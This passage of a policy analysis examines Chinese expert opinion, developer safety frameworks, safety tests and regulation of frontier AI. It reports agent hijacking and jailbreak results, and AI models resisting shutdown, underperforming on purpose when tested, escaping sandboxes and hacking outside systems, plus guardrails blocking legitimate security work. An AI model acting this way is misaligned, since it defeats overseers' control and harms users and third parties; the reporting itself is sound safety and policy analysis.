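| Support a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems? | 35% yes, 43% no | YouGov: 58–61% yes, 19–23% no. Rethink Priorities: 51% yes, 25% no |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% agreed | Ipsos: 35% |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agreed | Harris-MITRE: 82%. Rethink Priorities: 70% |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | YouGov: 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely |
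| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed | Rethink Priorities: 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Worried about AI's effects on daily life? | 49% little or not at all | Rethink Priorities: 72% little or not at all |

The students were more optimistic about AI than Americans and much less likely to support a pause, but they were just as supportive of regulation. They were also more likely than Americans to worry at least a little about AI's effects on their own lives. Respondents in both countries ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. About 61 percent of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

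A separate survey by Zeng's research center found a similar preference for rules over pauses. Of its Chinese respondents, 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91 percent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public services. If these answers reflect wider opinion, Chinese leaders would find it easier to explain safety testing at home than a pause in training.

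Surveys of the wider public show the same optimism. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents think AI is more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk, warns that this doesn't mean people in China are unafraid. Many of them remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and people may eagerly embrace a new technology because they fear being left behind.

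Corvino and Li point out that people in an authoritarian country may give the answers they think are safe. The students supplied their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so some may have doubted that they were anonymous. The answers on regulation and cooperation are the most doubtful, because the most popular ones matched the government's position. Elite students in Beijing also don't represent the whole country, and views may have changed a lot since 2024.

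Almost nothing is known about what Chinese AI researchers think as a group. The closest evidence is a 2023 survey in which Zeng's center polled students and scholars in AI-related fields. About 76 percent thought "strong AI", a term covering both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050.

Even in the West, the results of such surveys depend heavily on the question. In one poll, half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3 percent of researchers named a threat to human existence as their biggest worry. Both results can be true, since a person may see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more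 about fraud or unemployment. To find out whether Chinese researchers are less worried than American ones, someone would have to ask both groups the same question.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

The Chinese experts whose views reach English readers are an unusual group. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, Zhang Bo spent two years at an American university, and Fu is a career diplomat. Much of the analysis of Chinese views also comes from a few sources. Elmgren wrote the essay on Chinese scientists and co-wrote both main accounts of CnAISDA. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety work most closely, also advises Chinese developers. Their work is careful and often critical, but agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation.

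Chinese scientists' statements about AI risk are mostly not a performance for foreigners. Elmgren found that most of the statements in the essay were in Chinese, and that many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not publicized abroad. It is more reasonable to suspect CnAISDA of performing, since it exists mainly to talk to foreigners.

Pleasing the state is a more plausible motive. Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public, though they have considerable freedom where it has not settled on a view. Xi himself now warns about loss of control, so a scientist who repeats the warning in 2026 takes no risk and may gain influence. Huang's 2015 article and Zhang's 2022 speech are better evidence of sincere belief, because Xi had not yet announced a position for them to copy.

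The same limits may hide concern. An executive who thought Beijing was pushing AI too fast would have good cause to keep quiet, which is another reason not to read too much into company leaders' silence. Liang reportedly paused a funding round in response to the leak of his talk, which suggests that he wants outsiders to know little about his thinking.

Western executives have mixed motives too, as Amodei's critics argued. Altman has warned about superintelligence while trying to build it, so the fact that Liang and Tang are still building AGI doesn't prove they are unconcerned. But American executives can criticize their government more freely, and they have said far more about what might go wrong, which gives outsiders more promises to hold them to. If the head of a leading Chinese developer has made a promise like Altman and Brockman's to put human control before superintelligence, it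 is not widely known.

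## How Chinese developers test and release their models

The heads of China's leading AI companies say little about catastrophic risk, so their companies' actions are better evidence of how seriously they take it. Outsiders can see whether a developer publishes safety rules and test results, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and what it does before publicly releasing a model's weights. Chinese developers are well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these measures, though not behind every American company. In the second half of 2026, two Chinese startups changed how they release models because of the danger of hacking.

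### Yellow lines and red lines

Most leading American developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, three of them Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek). None of the three had published a framework by June 2026.

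The best-known Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed its central idea, a "yellow line" to warn developers before a model becomes intolerably dangerous, and presented it as a complement to policies like Anthropic's. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the two organizations published the full Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt.

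A red line in the framework is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early sign that a model is getting close to one. In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers look for warning signs with existing tests, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory research. The results place the model in one of three zones:

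- Green: the developer can release the model with ordinary precautions.
- Yellow: the developer must add stronger safeguards and get authorization first.
- Red: the developer suspends or restricts the model's development or release.

The framework's second version, like the first, mostly assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Its yellow-zone safeguards include verifying users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. A developer cannot do any of this once anyone can download the weights.

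In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a companion for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It advises developers to judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could create by retraining it. A professional team could remove the safeguards and repost the model for people with no technical skill. An ability that is tolerable in a closed model may therefore be too dangerous to release openly. The danger also depends on where people will run the model and how well society could withstand the harm.

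Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh all this in a single overall judgment, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has crossed a line. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. This omission is defensible in a supplement, since the main framework has red lines for loss of control, but it means Z.ai's contribution covers only misuse and accidents.

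Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, which shows that a leading commercial developer has thought about these problems in some detail. But the advice is for developers in general, and helping to write it does not commit Z.ai to following it.

American frameworks bind the companies that publish them only loosely. The Future of Life Institute found that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to stop a release. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

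### Tests by Chinese institutes

Shanghai AI Laboratory used its framework to evaluate about 20 models in 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds.

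The cyberattack result is out of date, because Chinese models have since become much better at hacking. A finding that a model is safe also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out its dangerous abilities. The laboratory has government backing and builds models itself, so it has some interest in a reassuring result. Still, it tested for most of the dangers that worry Western researchers, including deception and self-replication, and published what it found. Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing has also published a set of frontier-risk tests, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

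Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide. In each risk area, it scores a model's abilities and safeguards separately, then combines the scores into a risk index that rises as the model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve. Dishonesty is one early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

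The monitor's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found large differences between developers. On one safeguard test, 40 percent of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20 percent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every safeguard test. On an honesty test, just four models scored above 80.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The difference probably reflects what developers know how to do. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and check fairly easily whether it does, but nobody has a reliable method for making a model honest when it could gain from lying.

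In August, after launching a new version of the monitor, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An index can rise as models become more capable, even if their safeguards improve, and changes to the monitor may also explain part of the increase.

Concordia advises Chinese developers and writes frameworks with some of them, so it has reason to avoid embarrassing its partners. But the first report put two American model families ahead of every Chinese one on safeguards.

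### Attacks on the safeguards

The most detailed outside tests come from the US government. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including an open-weight model from OpenAI. It tried two kinds of attack on their safeguards:

- In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents running leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
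- In jailbreaking, a user phrases a forbidden request so that the model will answer it. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A slightly biased choice of tests would not explain differences this large, but all three DeepSeek models are now old.

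In June 2026, the CNAS report *Red Lines* repeated CAISI's 12-times figure for hijacking, so it is not a second finding on that point. Remler assessed seven Chinese developers and concluded that their models could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and that each new model was more politically aligned with the Party. CNAS studies threats to American security, and Remler used to work on AI policy at the State Department.

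Newer Chinese models have done better on some tests. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's ability to attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with seven of ten for the best American model. The network had no defenders,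 so a real company would be harder to attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how well those safeguards work.

Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. Concordia AI reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank has no obvious interest in making Chinese models look dangerous.

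Resistance to jailbreaking protects the public much less when a model is open, though, because users can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of an advanced method for making it forget dangerous knowledge. Resistance to hijacking matters more, because it protects honest users who have no wish to tamper with the model.

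Strong refusals can also hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, from July 2026, compares Chinese and Western companies. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng and UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company on 37 indicators. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

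| Company | Overall grade | Points | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
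| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies 0.74. That gap of about one point is half the gap between Anthropic and xAI, so a reader learns more from knowing which company built a model than from knowing which country it came from. Chinese practice will also look much worse to a policymaker who compares it with Anthropic's than to one who compares it with xAI's.

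All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test models. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, beating Meta. The reviewers thought the Chinese grades largely reflected the rules that companies in China must follow. They described leaving the biggest dangers entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". On existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+.

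Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That gives it a reason to grade every company harshly, but no obvious reason to favor American ones. A larger problem is that the grades rest mostly on public information. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test.

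The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the two most important Chinese release decisions.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tried the model first in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

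Z.ai deliberately created much of the danger by training GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai made these gains solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. That model's weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could have tried something similar without waiting for Z.ai.

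Two weeks is useful only if defenders use the time. Z.ai gave them some help by publishing a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and by offering to scan other projects for bugs. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

American developers have also staged releases, sometimes under pressure from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over their hacking abilities. Unlike Z.ai, a developer that keeps its model weights private can maintain such limits for as long as it likes. But Z.ai presented its delay as its own decision, so the delay may be better evidence of a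 company's concern than one that a government requested.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a safeguard that can remain effective after a model's weights are released. In October 2026, the company said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). It removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve its general programming skills.

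Moonshot tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The model scored 81 percent, and a version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent, InternetUA reported. The previous model had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth, and the released model was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

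A larger reduction may be difficult without damaging the product, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and Moonshot sells its models to programmers. Even so, filtering training data is the kind of safeguard best suited to open weights. Tse and colleagues describe it as one of the most durable defenses, because models that never learned dangerous material are much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. It is still incomplete, since a user can give the model the missing information while it is running.

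Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. Under that principle, it can release a very capable model as long as closed American models are better at hacking. If American developers stopped advancing their models, Chinese models would eventually reach the limit, and Moonshot would then have to withhold any open weights that extended it. This is only a stated aim and covers only hacking, but it is one of the few public statements by a Chinese developer that bear on what the company might do during an American pause.

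Moonshot may also have been preparing for state limits, since Beijing had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology a week earlier. That proposal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training data has to be filtered before or during training, so Moonshot must have decided to filter it before the proposal appeared. It may, however, have known the proposal was coming.

Moonshot had been less cautious with Kimi K3. It planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, four days after the American and British testers reported their results, and by August Kimi K3 was the leading open-weight model. The same testers had found it well below the American frontier, which Moonshot could reasonably have cited in its defence. But Tse and colleagues warn that many releases can add up to a large increase in risk even when each one looks acceptable by itself.

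### DeepSeek and ByteDance

DeepSeek is harder to judge because it has not published its internal tests for catastrophic risks. Outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests are, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a model's release. The Future of Life Institute lowered DeepSeek's overall grade from D to F in the first half of 2026, but the grade reflects the company's lack of disclosure as much as its conduct.

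DeepSeek has worked on at least one problem related to loss of control. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered the company's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task it was given. Amodei cited this kind of behavior when he called for a slowdown. But DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to fix the problem even if it weren't worried about catastrophe, because a coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product.

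The same newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. ByteDance, one of China's richest technology companies, probably has more money for safety work than the startups do. The department shows that the company is assigning people to safety, but it would be stronger evidence of concern if it could delay a launch, or if ByteDance published the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

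### Failures on both sides

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two US companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life index, have still had serious failures. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both companies reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into companies. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a UK test environment.

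Counting incidents would not show which country's developers are safer. American companies have more capable models and run more copies of them, which gives them more chances to fail. Their failures are also more likely to become public, because the companies publish more and face more scrutiny from journalists and Congress. If an agent escaped during a test inside a Chinese company and harmed nobody outside, the public might never hear about it.

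### Unwilling or unable

Weak testing can mean that a company doesn't care about the danger, or that it lacks the resources to do more. Chinese developers are short of computing power. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese founders think the shortage puts China about two years behind the United States.

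Safety work uses the same chips that developers need to train and run their models. To find out the worst an attacker could do with an open model, a developer has to retrain it to be as dangerous as possible and then run long tests on the result. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks also need laboratories, volunteers and specialists. A startup with few chips and a small staff might skip this work even if its founders were worried about the risks.

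Other measures cost little. A company could write a safety framework, publish a whistleblower policy or answer a survey with a few weeks of staff time. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba, which is much richer, did not, so lack of money can't explain why Alibaba didn't respond. Alibaba's overall score was almost identical to Z.ai's, and xAI scored below Z.ai despite having far more computing power than any Chinese startup, so money doesn't guarantee good practice either.

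Chinese developers may have reasons other than indifference for saying little about safety. The Future of Life Institute observed that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Chinese companies face different rules and may see no benefit in publishing documents that their regulators don't ask for. A Chinese developer that announced that its model could help someone build a weapon would also give American officials a reason to restrict it.

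The decisions by Z.ai and Moonshot are the best evidence that concern about misuse can change what Chinese companies do. Z.ai delayed a release by two weeks in a fast-moving market, and Moonshot accepted a lower score on a skill close to the one it sells, although both have much less computing power than their American rivals. Both companies were worried about hacking, which can hurt customers, embarrass the company and attract government attention. No Chinese company is publicly known to have delayed or weakened a model because it feared losing control of it.

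Free outside testing would help show whether startups are unwilling to test their models or unable to. If a government institute or university offered to test a model before its weights were released, and paid for the computing power, a startup could no longer say it lacked the means. It might still refuse a foreign government for fear of exposing its secrets, so an offer from a Chinese institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a fairer test of its willingness.

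## What the Chinese state regulates and what it fears

Chinese AI companies got their best safety grades for handling current harms, which is also where Chinese law is strictest. A company offering a chatbot to the public in China must test it, file it with a regulator and label its output. If the same company trains a model that could help someone make a virus, or that its own staff could lose control of, it gets plenty of official advice but has very few legal duties.

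### Before a chatbot can launch

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023. They were China's first specific regulation of generative AI services, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, and they cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer preparing to launch one goes through roughly these steps:

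1. It prepares the question banks that the CAC's content security standard calls for, including the 2,000 test questions that Colville described.
2. It tries at least 1,000 of those questions on the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of questions, which it ought to decline, and no more than 5 percent of a third set, which it ought to answer.
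3. It carries out a security assessment and files the service with the CAC through a provincial office. This duty covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot.
4. It labels AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

The third set of questions keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The content standard is formally a recommendation, but companies treat it as compulsory because the CAC judges filings by it. The CAC can order a company that breaks the Interim Measures to fix the problem or suspend the service.

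Chatbots that act like human companions face extra rules. Their providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when the service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. They must also show a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version of these rules bans virtual partners for minors.

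None of the four steps requires a developer to check whether its model can plan a cyberattack, deceive its testers or copy itself. The duties also come too late for those dangers, since they begin when a company opens a service to the public. A company can therefore train a much stronger model and use it internally without filing anything. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A similar accident could happen at a Chinese company before the CAC had looked at the model.

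China has also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the clause signals AI's importance but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

### How loss of control entered the framework

The CAC's main guidance on larger dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. There are three versions so far, and each new one treats loss of control as a more immediate problem than the one before.

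The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. That version also mentioned that AI could help people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and the second version to an instruction manual.

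Version 2.0, from September 2025, described a sudden leap in machine intelligence that might come before the bid for power. It also added "preventing loss of control" to the governing principles, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website said meant risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights two practical measures. Developers should be able to stop a system in an extreme situation with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", and they should keep sensitive material on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Moonshot later used the second method to limit hacking skills.

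TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* appeared on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

The committee also describes what existing models have reportedly done:

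- Some refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the script that was meant to stop them.
- Some noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and got into real outside systems.

TC260 lists such behavior among the inherent flaws of models, along with made-up answers. Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0 listed AI beyond human control as an extreme case among the indirect effects on society. The committee now also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks.

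However, Version 3.0 names innovation and development as the "first priority", so it does not support pacing AI development. It also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, because they can cut off China's supplies.

Chinese government documents are less consistent on biological risk. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) says that the CAC's latest framework recognizes this risk. But Concordia AI found that a November 2025 government white paper on arms control warned that AI could worsen chemical risks and did not mention AI in its section on biology. China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which may explain the emphasis on chemical risks.

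### What the framework can make companies do

None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who explained version 3.0 on state television, called it a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also said following it would help companies win users' trust.

In China, guidance on AI safety can quickly become formal standards. TC260 published a plan for turning version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework into technical standards four months after releasing the framework, and the standards for labelling AI content are already in force. Version 2.0 sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after its release, TC260 was looking for organizations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer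 expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States would.

So far TC260 has moved fastest on ordinary risks. According to Concordia AI, its priorities for new standards in 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, human-like services and personal data, but not weapons knowledge or self-improvement. The working group may address those later, since its chairman, Zhou Bowen, has asked it to anticipate frontier risks.

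### Agents, emergencies and a general law

Chinese officials moved faster on AI agents after ordinary people began using them. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned of security holes in February. The national computer emergency team issued its own warning in March, and then the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on agent safety in early February.

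In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for agents. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That phrase probably refers to incidents such as an agent deleting files without being asked, not a superintelligence seizing power. But the same safeguards would also be useful against a more dangerous system. A Chinese standards body has since mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

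Work on emergencies is at an earlier stage. In September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. They don't explicitly cover frontier risks, so a company whose model had copied itself to outside computers would have to classify the event under categories meant for other incidents.

A general AI law might settle who could order that company to stop. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* describes a preference for starting with "small, fast, and targeted" rules. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

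Chinese legal scholars have written their own drafts of a general AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of them, wants the State Council to have explicit power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that could threaten human survival. His group's latest proposals would also make developers monitor foundation models for catastrophic loss of control. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs a general law now.

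His proposal matters to the argument about a moratorium. The Chinese government could surely stop a company without a statute if its leaders wanted to. A statute would still be useful because it would have to specify which dangers justify a halt and who decides, and foreign governments could read it.

### What the leaders say

Chinese leaders have promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for years. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that the context suggested they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, not the technical safety of the systems.

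Xi went further in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, saying that AI should "always remain under human control" and using the phrase "loss of control". He had raised that danger in January at a Politburo meeting on future technologies in general. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford University, identifies the July speech as the first known time he applied it to AI specifically. The *Forum* also expresses doubt that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend.

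However, Xi asked officials to watch both "inherent" and "derivative" risks, which are TC260's terms. The committee uses "inherent" for flaws in the technology itself and "derivative" for wider effects, including AI that escapes human control. Xi's speechwriters had evidently read the framework or talked to people who had. That makes it more likely that he meant roughly what TC260 means, though it doesn't show how much he cares about the subject.

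State Security Minister Chen Yixin named six principal AI risks in a signed essay on 13 September, in a magazine linked to the CAC (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader might spread fast enough to cause unrest.

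Chen also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology, but he did not propose slowing AI development. His concern about American models gives him a reason to want equally strong Chinese ones.

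In November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considered this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it didn't call for slower development.

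### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report. It sorted risks by how harmful and likely they are and how mature the technology is. Dangers that are severe, likely and already present come first. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries come next, because they are likely but less harmful. CAICT rates loss of control over AGI as extremely harmful but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

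This is a reasoned position, and many Western officials would have accepted it in 2025. But CAICT partly counts the same fact twice when it lowers AGI's priority both because AGI is unlikely soon and because the technology is immature, since the immaturity is largely why AGI is unlikely soon. The report also predates the July 2026 break-in and TC260's statement that self-improvement has begun, so CAICT's estimate of the likelihood may have changed.

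CAICT took hacking much more seriously. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. According to ChinAI, people from CAICT, the AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote the report, so its priorities probably weren't CAICT's alone.

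In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests. The first results it published that year covered only agents on phones and other devices, and its plans for the first half of the year included only some of the new risks.

### Control against speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans misread China by expecting its AI debate to resemble their own. Americans debate safety and speed, focusing mostly on what a model might do. In China, Lee says, the main tension is between speed, especially how fast people adopt AI, and control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order.

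Lee divides the Chinese bureaucracy roughly as follows:

| Body | Main work on AI | Leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and political security | Control |
| CAC | Content rules, filings, security assessments, labels | Control |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including the AI+ adoption plan | Speed |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, including AI+ | Speed |
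| Local governments | Computing infrastructure and local adoption | Speed |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Ethics review; close to the small frontier-risk community | Concerned about frontier risk, but weaker |

Lee admits that the division is untidy. The industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules, for example, and all the bodies involved answer to the same Party leadership.

The argument explains Chen's remedies, and how Beijing can tighten rules on chatbots while telling the whole economy to use them. It also explains why a Chinese official can be sincerely worried about AI and see no reason to slow down, because someone who fears disorder will naturally want better monitoring.

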